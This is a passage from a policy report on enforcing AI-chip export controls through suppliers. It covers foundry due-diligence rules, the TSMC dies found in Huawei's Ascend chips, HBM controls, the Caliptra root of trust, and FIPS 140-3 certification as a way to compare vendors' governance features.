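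The number of companies matters more for enforcement than their exact market shares. An AI chip startup adds one more designer for a regulator to watch, but it will probably order from one of the same foundries. It can't easily switch foundries, because each has its own manufacturing process and the startup would have to redesign much of its chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave a similar reason for making foundries file reports. It said that only a few foundries can make these chips, and that they can help verify the much larger number of designers and packagers they work with.

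### The dies that reached Huawei

US rules barred TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei, but Huawei got them anyway. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found that TSMC had made the processor die in Huawei's Ascend 910B. Earlier reports had attributed the die to the Chinese foundry SMIC. The die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company, according to the South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine over chip*. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, which denied having any direct business links with Huawei (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*).

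By then Huawei had a large stock of the dies. Government officials told the think tank CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei* puts the number at nearly 3 million. Huawei's next chip, the 910C, uses two dies, so even 2 million would be enough for a million 910Cs, more than the roughly 800,000 Ascend chips SemiAnalysis projected for all of 2025.

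The stock lasted a long time. In October 2025, TechInsights reported finding TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C, along with an older type of HBM and other parts from Samsung and SK Hynix (Bloomberg, *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips*, 2025). Huawei may have bought the memory before the United States restricted it.

In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the US investigation, though it was unclear how or when the case would end (Cao, 2025, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*). US law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal sales. A $1 billion fine would be about $330 per die for 3 million dies.

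TSMC had the design file and made the dies, but an outside laboratory publicly linked them to Huawei, after Huawei had put them in finished products. A foundry is therefore a weak safeguard if it relies on what its customer says about a chip.

### How the foundry rule works

Before 2025, BIS relied mainly on foundries to investigate orders for products that would combine HBM with more than 50 billion transistors. BIS concluded that a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance thresholds for a controlled AI chip. A customer could also order dies just under the limit and have another company package them into a more powerful product.

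Foundries often couldn't work out a chip's performance for themselves. Contracts could forbid them to analyze the design file, and the analysis is difficult even with permission. So BIS built the January 2025 rule around two things that suppliers can measure, the manufacturing process and the number of transistors. Suppliers had to comply from January 31, 2025. The rule covers foundries and the outside companies that package and test chips, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* explains. It works in four steps:

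1. The foundry looks at the process. If it makes a logic chip on a "16/14-nanometer" process or a more advanced one, the rule presumes that the chip is an AI chip under 3A090.a, meant for data centers.
2. The foundry looks at the designer. An "approved" or "authorized" designer's word about the chip is enough to overcome the presumption.
3. If the designer is neither, the chip can still pass on its transistor count. Either the foundry packages the chip and confirms the count itself, or one of the 24 approved packagers does. The usual limit is 30 billion transistors in the finished package.
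4. If the chip fails these tests, the supplier must treat it as a controlled AI chip and get a license wherever one is required.

BIS initially approved 33 designers. They include Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Broadcom and Cerebras, but not smaller AI chip companies such as Groq and Tenstorrent. To join the list, a company applies to a committee of several US agencies, which considers the company's ownership, compliance record and ability to prevent diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo can't join.

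Authorized status is a temporary alternative for designers based in Taiwan or in certain countries that cooperate on export controls. These designers must answer questions about their business, and the foundry must send BIS the answers each quarter, along with the names and quantities of the chips it sold them. The questions cover warning signs such as a shipping company listed as the final destination or a customer who seems to be overpaying.

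Designers could originally hold this status without applying until April 13, 2026. On April 7, BIS extended the deadline to December 31, partly to give itself more time to process applications to join the approved list (Bureau of Industry and Security). A designer that applies on the last day can stay authorized for another 180 days, until late June 2027. BIS expected the extension to add about 20 approved designers. If BIS needed two years to vet companies mostly on paper, it would probably need longer to evaluate a security feature in each of their chips.

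The transistor limit is easy to apply but only loosely related to performance. An H100, with 80 billion transistors, far exceeds it. But a chip with the same design scaled down to just under 30 billion transistors would have a total processing performance of about 5,900, still above the 4,800 threshold for control under 3A090.a. That chip would overcome the presumption even though it is controlled, and the foundry might never find out.

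### The November 2026 change

BIS closed part of this gap in November 2026. According to Electronic Times, a Korean newspaper, designers can no longer rely on a low transistor count if they or their ultimate parent are located in China, Russia or another country of concern, or if they are located in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers now need approved or authorized status, or their supplier needs a license. The newspaper says the change targets Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia that split an AI chip into pieces, each with a transistor count below the limit.

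The foundries reacted within days. TSMC will halt some Chinese orders on 16-nanometer and smaller processes until the customers have US licenses, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers without licenses will mostly have to use TSMC's older 28- and 40-nanometer processes, with no HBM or advanced packaging. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that Samsung also told Chinese customers it was pausing some shipments, and that the Financial Times named Baidu's chip business and ByteDance among those customers. The size of the pause is unconfirmed.

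The foundries' response to the BIS rule is the best available evidence that a rule on suppliers can work quickly. BIS filed the rule, which didn't require any chip designer's agreement, on November 16, and by November 20 the two largest advanced foundries were reportedly turning away or delaying orders.

The change also affected chips that BIS has little reason to stop. Most modern phone processors are made with a process covered by the presumption, and Chinese designers can no longer escape it by showing that their chips aren't for AI. An industry source told the Financial Times that the United States would probably license phone chips but that the delays could seriously disrupt production. If a mandate for governance features used the same presumption, it would need a quick way to let phone chips through.

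### Controls on memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added paragraph 3A090.c, which covers memory stacks with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Each of the five stacks in an H100 provides about 670 gigabytes per second. If a stack occupies about 110 square millimeters, its bandwidth density is about 6, three times the threshold.

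The memory control blocks a simple way around a foundry rule. A Chinese company that gets processor dies from SMIC, or through a front company, still needs memory fast enough to supply them with data. BIS can make that memory harder to get by dealing with three memory makers, even if it never finds the dies.

The November 2026 limits on data centers leave out separately sold HBM, according to Morrison Foerster. That omission makes sense because a memory stack provides no computing power until someone packages it with a processor.

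### Turning the gate into a requirement for a feature

How BIS's rule treats a chip depends on who designed it and how large it is. BIS could use the rule to require governance features by changing what a designer has to do to get on the approved list. A company might have to build in a signing key for location checks, or a meter, and let an outside laboratory evaluate the design. TSMC would still only have to check whether the designer and the product were on a list.

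BIS already attaches other conditions to its permissions. Under the January 2026 policy, exporters seeking to sell H200-class chips to China must certify that making them won't divert foundry capacity from similar or more advanced chips (Bureau of Industry and Security). A condition about a chip's security features would be a bigger technical step, but it would also rely on BIS's power to withhold permission.

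Some chips have more than one designer. Broadcom worked with Google on TPUs and with OpenAI on its custom chip. Broadcom and Google's parent company are both on the original approved list, but OpenAI isn't, so a rule would need to state which company had to build in the feature and be responsible for it afterward. The simplest solution is to certify each product as well as the company behind it.

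#### What a foundry can check

A designer sends the foundry a layout file, which describes the shapes on every layer of the chip. The foundry can compute a short cryptographic fingerprint of the file and compare it with the fingerprint of the version that the laboratory approved. The foundry wouldn't have to understand the design or reveal it to anyone. Any change to the layout, even a bug fix, would change the fingerprint, so the designer would need a new approval.

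A foundry could also search the layout for a standard security block. This is a weaker check, because the block can be present but disconnected, or another circuit can bypass it. Finding a deliberate bypass among 80 billion transistors would be very hard, especially for a foundry without the designer's description of what each part does.

How much a foundry can check depends on the feature. Ansari explains that in the design with thousands of small security blocks, the license provider's public key sits in a memory whose contents are part of the layout. A foundry could in principle confirm that the blocks are there and contain the right key. With a sealed guarantee processor, the packager or server builder would have to check the enclosure. A meter that reuses a chip's existing counters leaves almost nothing for a foundry to check.

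The main gap is firmware, which vendors write separately and can replace at any time. Even if a chip's layout is perfect, a later update could turn the meter off. The foundry also can't vouch for a chip's secret keys, because vendors usually write them into the chip after the wafer is finished. If the vendor keeps a copy, another device could impersonate the chip.

#### What packagers and memory makers can add

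| Supplier | Can check | Can't check | Can refuse to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Process, die size, match with an approved layout | Firmware, secret keys, later updates | Make the wafers |
| Packager | Number of dies and memory stacks, and the finished chip's response to a test | Later updates, or copies of the keys | Assemble or release the chip |
| Memory maker | Who bought the stacks, and how many | The processor | Supply the stacks |

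Packagers come closest to testing the feature itself, because many of them switch on finished chips to find faulty ones. In the same step, they could send each chip a challenge, check the signed reply and record the chip's identity number. This would confirm that the key and the original firmware worked when the chip left the plant. The recorded numbers would also give a regulator a list of every new chip, which would be useful against smuggling even if the feature later failed.

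Memory makers' sales records provide an independent count of accelerators, even though the makers know nothing about the processor. Suppose they ship 800,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to a packager whose accelerators use eight each, enough for 100,000 accelerators. If the packager reports 90,000 approved chips and 5,000 scrapped ones, it should be able to produce the other 40,000 stacks or explain where they went. The method works only for designs that use HBM, so it would not count a chip like Groq's first, which keeps all its memory on the die.

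None of the suppliers can monitor a chip after it is sold. The regulator could instead remove a designer from the approved list if the designer disabled the governance feature in an update. This would be a serious threat to Nvidia, which constantly needs new wafers. But removal would block production of all of the advanced chips of a company like AMD, including ordinary processors, and a government might hesitate to impose such a large penalty. A rule that suspended only the product concerned would be more credible.

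Enforcement also requires detecting violations. TechInsights found the Huawei dies by taking apart finished products, and a regulator could pay a laboratory to run similar tests on accelerators bought on the open market. The laboratory could compare the silicon with the approved layout and check whether the latest firmware still runs the governance feature.

### Liability and jurisdiction

A gate works only if suppliers have more to lose by letting a chip through than they earn from making it. Suppose a foundry keeps half of an order's revenue as profit. If the fine is twice the value of the order, breaking the rule loses money on average once the chance of being caught is above 25 percent. Actual fines can be much smaller. In June 2026 Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over $72 million in sales to Huawei (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*).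 At that rate, a fine would only cancel the foundry's profit, even if the foundry were certain to be caught. It would also fear losing access to American equipment and customers, though.

Higher fines would help with careless or dishonest suppliers but not with checks that a supplier can't perform. If TSMC were liable whenever a customer's meter had a flaw, it might refuse designers it didn't know well. It would be fairer to hold a foundry responsible for making only approved layouts, a packager for its tests and its count, and the designer for whether the feature works.

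The most important suppliers are in Taiwan and South Korea. US rules apply to TSMC's factories in Taiwan because they use American technology, which is how the United States could investigate chips that a Taiwanese company made for a Chinese one. BIS therefore has a good deal of power, but the governments of Taiwan and South Korea could resist a much broader requirement. South Korea already has a commercial interest, since six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean and, according to Electronic Times, the November change could hurt them and Samsung's foundry business.

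A company and its factories can also fall under different governments. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) examines countries' participation in 137 elements of the AI supply chain. It links Vietnamese companies to only one element but finds four on Vietnamese territory, including outsourced packaging and testing. It cautions that neither a headquarters nor a factory is enough to give a government control. An enforcement step that depended on plant inspections would need the host country's cooperation, whoever owned the plant.

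BIS might be able to use production abroad to regulate chips that ordinary export rules miss. As written, the January 2025 rule covered transfers within any country, so it could apply when TSMC sent a wafer to a packager elsewhere in Taiwan, even if the finished chip was going to a data center in Indiana. BIS withdrew the worldwide license requirement in November 2026. If it restored the requirement in order to put meters in American companies' domestic chips, it could expect a legal challenge like the one to the broadcast flag. The requirement still wouldn't cover chips made and packaged entirely in the United States. A statute that covered production directly would be much safer.

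The Chip Security Act exempts foundries, so Commerce couldn't use it to make TSMC turn away designs that lack a security mechanism. The exemption is reasonable for a law about tracking exports, because TSMC doesn't control the finished product. Commerce could still use its power under the act to demand the production counts needed to check designers' records.

### Factories outside the gate

China's own factories are the hardest obstacle to enforcement through suppliers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates, conservatively, that SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometer and more advanced chips will grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own factories, and US export controls don't cover all of them.

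Even if only a third of the dies worked, SMIC could make 800,000 of Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, in a year with about 5 percent of its 2026 capacity. Each chip has two dies of about 400 square millimeters each, according to Epoch AI. A standard wafer has room for about 140 of these dies, so at that yield it would produce about 23 chips. The dies in the earlier 910C were about 665 square millimeters. Epoch thinks Huawei probably shrank them because it now depends more on SMIC, and a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect.

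Memory may therefore hold Huawei back more than processors do, which makes the three HBM makers especially valuable as points of enforcement. But Huawei is replacing them too, and the 950 uses memory that Huawei designed itself. The faster version, planned for the last quarter of 2026, is supposed to read 4,000 gigabytes a second, more than an H100. The specification doesn't show how many of these chips Huawei can make.

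Ansari warns that manufacturing may stay concentrated enough for this kind of governance only for about as long as it takes to develop the features and spread them. The warning applies most strongly to an agreement with China, which would need meters in chips from SMIC as well as TSMC. Chinese factories would be much less of an obstacle to binding Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, because US rules would make it very hard for those companies to move production to SMIC.

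## Caliptra and other open security cores as a common base

Caliptra is an open-source design for a root of trust that companies can build into their data-center chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project and published its first code in October 2022, according to Hot Chips' *Caliptra* (2023). It is the most developed example of a security standard that competing vendors might adopt without a law requiring it. A regulator could use it to identify a chip and check its firmware, but it doesn't locate chips, meter their work or limit their use. Large cloud companies want identity and firmware checks for their own protection, so customer demand could spread those widely, but customers have much less reason to ask for location tracking, metering or usage limits.

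### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

Caliptra is a small computer inside a larger chip, with its own processor, memory and cryptographic circuits. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the Linux Foundation group that maintains the code, gives Caliptra's size as about a quarter of a square millimeter, or 0.03 percent of an 800-square-millimeter accelerator.

During manufacturing, the vendor burns a random secret into the chip's fuses, which nobody can reset. The fuses hold the secret in encrypted form, and only Caliptra's circuits have the key to decrypt it. When the chip powers on, those circuits decrypt the secret, use it to derive the chip's permanent identity and erase the decrypted copy. The current specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, describes a chain of four keys, each with a certificate signed by the level above:

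| Key | What Caliptra derives it from | Who signs its certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent identity | The secret in the fuses | The vendor, at the factory |
| Owner's identity | The same secret, plus random values that the owner can burn in | The permanent identity |
| First firmware key | The level above, plus a fingerprint of the first firmware and the chip's debug settings | The owner's identity |
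| Main firmware key | The level above, plus a fingerprint of the main firmware | The first firmware key |

This method, called DICE, comes from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. If someone alters one line of Caliptra's main firmware, the fingerprint changes, so Caliptra derives a different key, and that key's certificate records the new fingerprint. The altered firmware can't be passed off as the original because it never gets the original's key.

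The four keys cover only Caliptra's own firmware. To cover the rest of the chip, each piece of startup code takes a fingerprint, called a measurement, of the next piece and gives the measurement to Caliptra before running that piece.

A remote verifier can then request the measurements, which the chip signs with a key that traces back to its permanent identity. The verifier can compare them with a list of approved firmware, as Nvidia's attestation service does. The request includes a random number that the chip must also sign, so the chip can't reuse an old reply.

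Caliptra's measurements are only as trustworthy as the code that takes them. In its original "passive" mode, the accelerator's own startup code does most of the measuring. The specification lists false measurements from the chip as a threat but gives no countermeasure. Version 2.0 added a "subsystem" mode, in which Caliptra itself checks and approves the firmware that the rest of the chip loads. An inspector who didn't fully trust the vendor would have good reason to insist on subsystem mode.

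### Current version and license

The latest release is version 2.1, which CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced in October 2025. Engineers have since been working on version 2.2, which adds a USB connection for loading firmware, according to CHIPS Alliance (2026).

The most important recent change is protection against quantum computers, which could eventually forge the elliptic-curve signatures that most devices now use. Caliptra's certificates now carry both an elliptic-curve signature and one made with ML-DSA-87, a newer scheme designed to resist quantum attacks. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* shows that version 2.0 also introduced ML-DSA signatures on firmware, and version 2.1 added ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant way to agree on encryption keys. This protection matters for any long-lived register of chips because nobody can replace a chip's permanent identity after manufacture, so an attacker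 who broke the signature scheme could impersonate chips already in use.

The Apache 2.0 license lets anyone use or modify both the circuit design and the firmware for free. But a committee of the four founders decides who may use the trademark, according to the CHIPS Alliance presentation *Caliptra* (2025). The committee settles major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, which requires three of the four founders.

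### OpenTitan and the shared protocols

OpenTitan is another open-source root of trust, also under the Apache license. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) explains how Google uses both designs. Google puts OpenTitan in its Titan chips, which sit on a server's motherboard between the processors and the memory that holds their startup firmware. Caliptra sits inside the processor. Someone who opens a server can tamper with the wiring between a Titan chip and a processor, but can't reach Caliptra that way.

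Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend either design as the basis for their guarantee processor. For tracking accelerators, a core inside the chip is the better choice, because a smuggler can move an accelerator to another motherboard and leave a separate security chip behind.

Vendors can produce comparable reports without using the same core. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the standards body DMTF, defines the messages a device uses to present its certificates and signed measurements. The Open Compute Project, through which cloud companies and their suppliers agree on hardware designs, requires devices to have a cryptographic identity for signing such reports. It also runs a security review program and has rules for recovering corrupted firmware.

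Nvidia's BlueField-4, a networking processor for AI servers, has a hardware root of trust and supports SPDM 1.1, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Launches BlueField-4 DPU*. A verifier could therefore request a report from it much as it would from a chip containing Caliptra. The verifier would still need each vendor's list of approved firmware to interpret the reports.

### Which accelerators contain it

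Caliptra has taken longer to reach the market than its founders hoped. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, written soon after the launch, reported that Google and Microsoft aimed to put it in their chips in 2024. By April 2024, Shah expected the first chips with Caliptra in 2026 (*Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon*, 2024).

*CHIPS Alliance 2025* (Mains, 2026) describes "widespread adoption" of Caliptra in chips for cloud computing, memory and storage. Mains named no products, and he had an interest in Caliptra's success because he ran the organization that hosts it. The clearest example is Axiado's use of Caliptra in a supporting chip that controls and secures servers.

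The evidence for AI accelerators is weaker. Google has committed to using Caliptra in its own cloud chips, and its 2024 account lists TPUs among the kinds of chip Caliptra helps protect. The TPU v7 (Ironwood) has an on-chip root of trust, according to TechBriefly's *Google details Ironwood TPU for large scale inference* (2025). This is probably Caliptra, but the article doesn't identify it.

Microsoft has made the same commitment for its own cloud chips, and AMD has made one for its server chips. Neither commitment names an accelerator, so they don't establish that Microsoft's Maia or AMD's MI series contains Caliptra. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) lists Caliptra as part of the security design of Microsoft's cloud. It also describes a security chip that went into every new Azure server in 2025, but that is a separate product for storing encryption keys.

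Nvidia helped found Caliptra, but the H100 relies on Nvidia's own root of trust, and Nvidia runs its own public service for the certificates that verifiers need. Amazon isn't a founder and protects its servers with Nitro. Intel was promoting its own on-chip security technology in 2024, but by August 2026 it had joined CHIPS Alliance, and one of its engineers was due to speak on a panel about Caliptra and other security tools. Joining doesn't commit Intel to putting Caliptra in an accelerator.

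Nvidia and Amazon designed the chips that provided nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If none of those chips contain Caliptra, a rule that relied on it would miss most existing capacity, even if every TPU and AMD accelerator had it.

### What a regulator could do with it

If a regulator kept a register of every exported accelerator, a chip with Caliptra could prove which entry it matched and what firmware it was running. If a vendor issued an update that turned off a location check or a meter, the chip's next report would show that the firmware had changed. The regulator could then ask the vendor why, although Caliptra wouldn't have blocked the update.

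Caliptra could also help reduce the risk that a vendor keeps copies of its chips' secrets. Under the current specification, a chip can generate its secret with its own random number generator, or the vendor can supply the secret from outside. A regulator could require chips to generate their own secrets, but someone would still have to check that the factory had used that option.

Caliptra's open design would help an agreement between governments. Petrie and colleagues argue that rival states could trust a guarantee processor only if its design were fully open source and they could audit it. American and Chinese engineers could both read Caliptra's code, and Microsoft has already paid for an outside review of an early version, described in NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023). The engineers would find it harder to confirm that a finished chip matched the published design.

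#### Location, metering and licensing

For location checks, Caliptra provides the signed reply but not the timing or the landmark servers. If signing adds 5 milliseconds to a reply, the estimate of the chip's maximum distance from the server grows by about 500 kilometers, unless the verifier knows how much time to subtract. A common core could make that delay more predictable across vendors if they ran it at similar speeds.

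Metering would need additional hardware, because Caliptra has no counter for the accelerator's work. Each vendor would have to connect a meter to its own arithmetic circuits, which differ greatly between a GPU and a TPU. Caliptra 2.0 added a second small processor for the vendor's own firmware. That processor could read the meter, and Caliptra could report whether the processor was running the approved firmware. This would make the meters' reports similar, but it wouldn't show that two vendors' meters counted the same thing.

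Caliptra's closest equivalent to licensing is its requirement that both the vendor and the chip's owner sign its firmware. A chip can refuse to load firmware that lacks either signature. But the approval doesn't expire or limit how much computing the chip does. Once the firmware is running, an owner could use the chip for a small experiment or a forbidden training run.

#### Physical attacks

Caliptra's designers assume that an attacker may have physical access to the chip. They consider attacks that disturb its power supply or deduce its keys from its power consumption, but exclude attacks that open the chip's package. They leave physical countermeasures to each vendor, so two chips with identical Caliptra code could differ greatly in how well they protect their secrets.

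Excluding those attacks makes sense for a cloud company worried about a dishonest supplier or technician, but it makes less sense for a governance regime, where the attacker may be the chip's owner. One of Caliptra's protections lets the owner burn new random values into the chip, so that a thief who copied the secret before delivery can't imitate the owner's new identity. This protection assumes that the owner is honest, so it doesn't help a regulator if the owner is the smuggler.

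The specification also describes the key that decrypts the fuses as a "class" key, which suggests that many chips of the same design share it. An attacker who extracted it from one chip would still have to read the fuses on each of the others, but the second chip would probably be easier to break than the first.

Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, because preventing it completely is unrealistic. By that standard, Caliptra combined with seals and regular inspections might be good enough for a known data center, but much less so for a smuggled chip that inspectors can't find.

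#### Who receives the reports

Caliptra doesn't include an authority to receive and judge the reports. The vendor certifies each chip's permanent identity, and no common service cancels the certificates of compromised chips. The project recommends, but doesn't require, that vendors run a service to cancel the certificates for permanent identities. Regulators using Caliptra as it stands would still depend on each vendor to vouch for its own chips.

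Engineers from Google and AMD have worked on a specification that could reduce this dependence. It lets a data-center operator or its customer install their own certificate on a device after checking that the device is genuine. Until now, operators have needed a different method for each vendor. CHIPS Alliance expects the feature to become part of SPDM 1.5.

A regulator could use the same process to enroll each chip at the packaging plant. It would have to trust the vendor's certificate only at enrollment, and could then check the chip against its own records. The specification is meant for companies that want to manage their own machines, so a regulator would still need a law or a contract to make the chip's owner cooperate.

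### Who asks for a common core

Caliptra began with demand from two large customers. SemiAnalysis understood that Microsoft and Google had each wanted a different root of trust in their suppliers' chips, and that AMD tried to get them to agree on one design. SemiAnalysis expected both companies to require Caliptra in the processors, networking chips and storage controllers they bought. Shah later reported that Google was working with suppliers to include it.

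The companies behind Caliptra wanted to protect data. Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* presents Caliptra as a way to prove that the hardware protections around a customer's confidential work are in place. A bank that rents a server wants this proof, and a cloud company can earn money by providing it.

A few large customers could spread the core well beyond their own data centers. Designing and manufacturing a second version of a chip is expensive, so if AMD adds Caliptra to an accelerator for Microsoft, it will probably sell the same chip to everyone else. A neocloud in Malaysia would then get a chip with a checkable identity without asking for one. This is the best argument for relying on a voluntary standard. The free design also saves startups work.

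But other companies have little reason to switch. Amazon designs its own accelerators and runs its own data centers, and its Nitro system already does much of what the company needs. Nvidia's customers use its existing attestation service, and its chips are so scarce that even Microsoft may struggle to insist on a different core. Nvidia can easily take part in the project without putting Caliptra in its GPUs. Huawei could use the code under the license, but Google and Microsoft put no pressure on it because they don't buy its accelerators.

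Customer demand is even less likely to produce a meter or a license check. A cloud company gains from proving that nobody has tampered with its machines, but it gains little from letting a government count the operations those machines run. Looser export rules could change that for chips sold abroad, though they wouldn't give Google a reason to meter the TPUs it keeps in the United States.

Caliptra's engineers have also tried to keep other functions out of the core. SemiAnalysis quotes AMD's Hemaprabhu Jayanna saying that Caliptra is "not a landing pad for vendor 'value adds'". In the same article, Microsoft's Bryan Kelly warns that security technologies get weaker as companies add features to them. This is a serious objection to putting a meter inside the core, because every added function gives attackers more to exploit. It applies less to a meter outside the core that uses Caliptra only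 to sign its reports.

The project adds functions that its members want. Version 2.1 includes a system for managing storage drives' encryption keys, which Microsoft developed with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm. A governance feature would be harder to get approved. Even if Google and Microsoft supported it, AMD and Nvidia could block it under the three-quarters rule. All four companies design accelerators, so each would be voting on a limit that might apply to its own products.

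A regulator would also have to consider who pays for maintenance. Mains was due to retire in March 2026, and the chair of the CHIPS Alliance board was to lead the organization until it found a replacement. CHIPS Alliance's *Our Vision and Priorities for 2026* links the move to a more community-led structure to its long-term finances. The founders have strong reasons to keep Caliptra working for their own chips, but they may not want to fund features that only governments need.

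A law could create demand for a common security core even if customers don't ask for one. AMD had a reason to promote a common core when two large customers wanted different ones, and vendors would have a similar reason if several governments imposed different identity rules. Getting a common core into chips would still take years. Caliptra's founders published its code in 2022, and Shah didn't expect the first chips with it until 2026. The June text of the Chip Security Act gives Commerce only a year to write its regulations. Commerce could move faster by requiring SPDM reports from whatever root of trust a chip already has and letting vendors decide whether to adopt Caliptra in later designs.

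## Testing whether different vendors' features are equally trustworthy

If regulators let Nvidia, Google and Cerebras each verify location in their own way, they need to know that a passed location check is equally reliable on every vendor's chips. Existing certification schemes cover part of this, especially how well a chip protects its keys, but none of the main ones has a standard test of location verification for AI chips. For exports, the most practical arrangement is probably to have independent laboratories test every vendor's feature against the same set of requirements and let the government decide which chips need a certificate. An agreement with China would need a certifier that both sides trusted.

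### What has to be equal

Suppose two vendors' chips both report that they are in Singapore. One chip signs its report inside a protected core. The other relies on an ordinary program on the server that looks up the server's internet address. The reports look identical on a regulator's screen, but anyone with an administrator's password could rewrite the program.

*FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a guide for driver developers, describes a security processor in Nvidia's recent GPUs. It starts as soon as the GPU has power and runs independently of the server's main processor. The security processor helps against a dishonest administrator but much less against someone who opens the chip. Ansari notes that the H100's protections were meant for cloud customers sharing machines and don't protect the GPU itself from physical attack.

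Two features are equally trustworthy if the same attacker would find it about equally hard to make either produce a false result, and if outsiders have tested both equally well. Whether two features meet this standard depends on five things.

Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker: companies avoiding costs or rules, well-funded groups outside government, and states with laboratories for taking chips apart. A feature that stops a company from editing software may fail against a group that can buy specialized equipment. States could also break individual chips, but Ansari thinks they are more likely to tamper with the design or the factory, because that could affect a whole production run. Testing only the finished chips could miss such tampering.

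The security of a vendor's keys depends partly on whether each chip creates its own secret key, whether the vendor keeps a copy, and whether breaking one chip makes the next one easier to break.

A location check can wrongly pass a chip that is in a forbidden country, or raise a false alarm about one that isn't. Suppose a vendor has 100,000 chips abroad, smugglers have moved 100 of them into forbidden countries, and the check catches all 100. If 1 percent of the other chips also fail, the regulator gets about 1,100 alarms, and only 9 percent are real. With a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent, it gets about 110 alarms, and 91 percent are real.

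Repeating the check removes false alarms caused by slow internet traffic, but not those with a lasting cause. Nvidia warned customers that some genuine Hopper GPUs were failing attestation because a memory repair had changed the measurements being checked. Older drivers didn't recognize the change, so those GPUs would keep failing until the owner updated the driver.

Vendors can replace firmware after a test, so two features that were equally trustworthy when tested could soon differ if only one vendor has outsiders review its updates.

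Researchers have found weaknesses in several vendors' protected-execution features, so a vendor's own assurance isn't enough. A laboratory test may not be independent either, because the vendor can influence the result by choosing the laboratory, paying it or supplying the samples.

### FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that store keys and encrypt or sign data. A module can be a program, a chip or an entire router, so the standard already applies to very different products. According to *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), independent laboratories test the modules. NIST, which like BIS is part of the Commerce Department, then reviews the laboratories' reports jointly with Canada's cybersecurity agency. More than 1,000 modules have active certificates,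 which normally last five years. Vendors take part because US agencies must treat data protected by uncertified encryption as unprotected.

The standard has four levels. Level 1 requires very little physical protection, level 2 requires that tampering with a module leave signs, and levels 3 and 4 require increasingly strong defenses against tampering. So two certified chips may not be equally secure.

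Nvidia's H100 has a level 2 certificate, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia get it. The certificate is good evidence that the GPU's cryptography meets the standard, but it doesn't cover the accuracy of a location check. Certification was also slow. The H100 joined the list of products in laboratory testing on February 22, 2024, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, and was still on it almost 17 months later, when Nvidia was already selling the next generation.

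Lawlor (2025), in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, a presentation from a testing laboratory, estimates that the whole process takes about a year for a typical level 1 module, but testing takes only two to four months of that. Most of the rest was waiting, because 23 laboratories were sending reports to a government program of about 15 people. Amazon's Nitro security engine spent at least 377 days on the government's list of modules in process, 329 of them waiting for a review to begin, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

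The wait has since become much shorter. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for November 26, 2026, had 181 modules, down from 236 in September 2025. Only 13 of the 181 were waiting for review to start, and nine of those had joined the queue within the previous month. An Nvidia module that joined the list in August 2026 was under review 26 days later, according to sec-certs.

Reviews can still be slow once they start, because NIST and the laboratory exchange comments until they have settled every problem. The software company SafeLogic submitted a module on May 19, 2026, and expected a certificate by the end of the year (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). Six months later, NIST was still working through the comments. Laboratory testing can also be slow. AMD's Versal, a reprogrammable chip, had been at that stage since August 2025, according to the latest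 version of NIST's *IUT List*, from late November 2026.

NIST hopes to save time by automating some of this work. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial system in which laboratories submit test evidence in a standard format that software can process. This should help with routine document checks, but it won't replace engineers' attempts to break a chip's security.

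NIST charges between $16,000 and $19,000 to review a new module, depending on the level. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the whole process, including laboratories and consultants, can easily cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months. The time estimate dates from when the queue was much longer.

Certificates also complicate updates. NIST (2025) lets a product carry the FIPS label only while it uses the exact version that passed. A vendor that fixes a security flaw must therefore either delay the fix or ship an uncertified version. NIST reduces the problem by charging only $2,500 to review a fix for a known vulnerability, but the vendor still has to wait for the review.

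### Common Criteria

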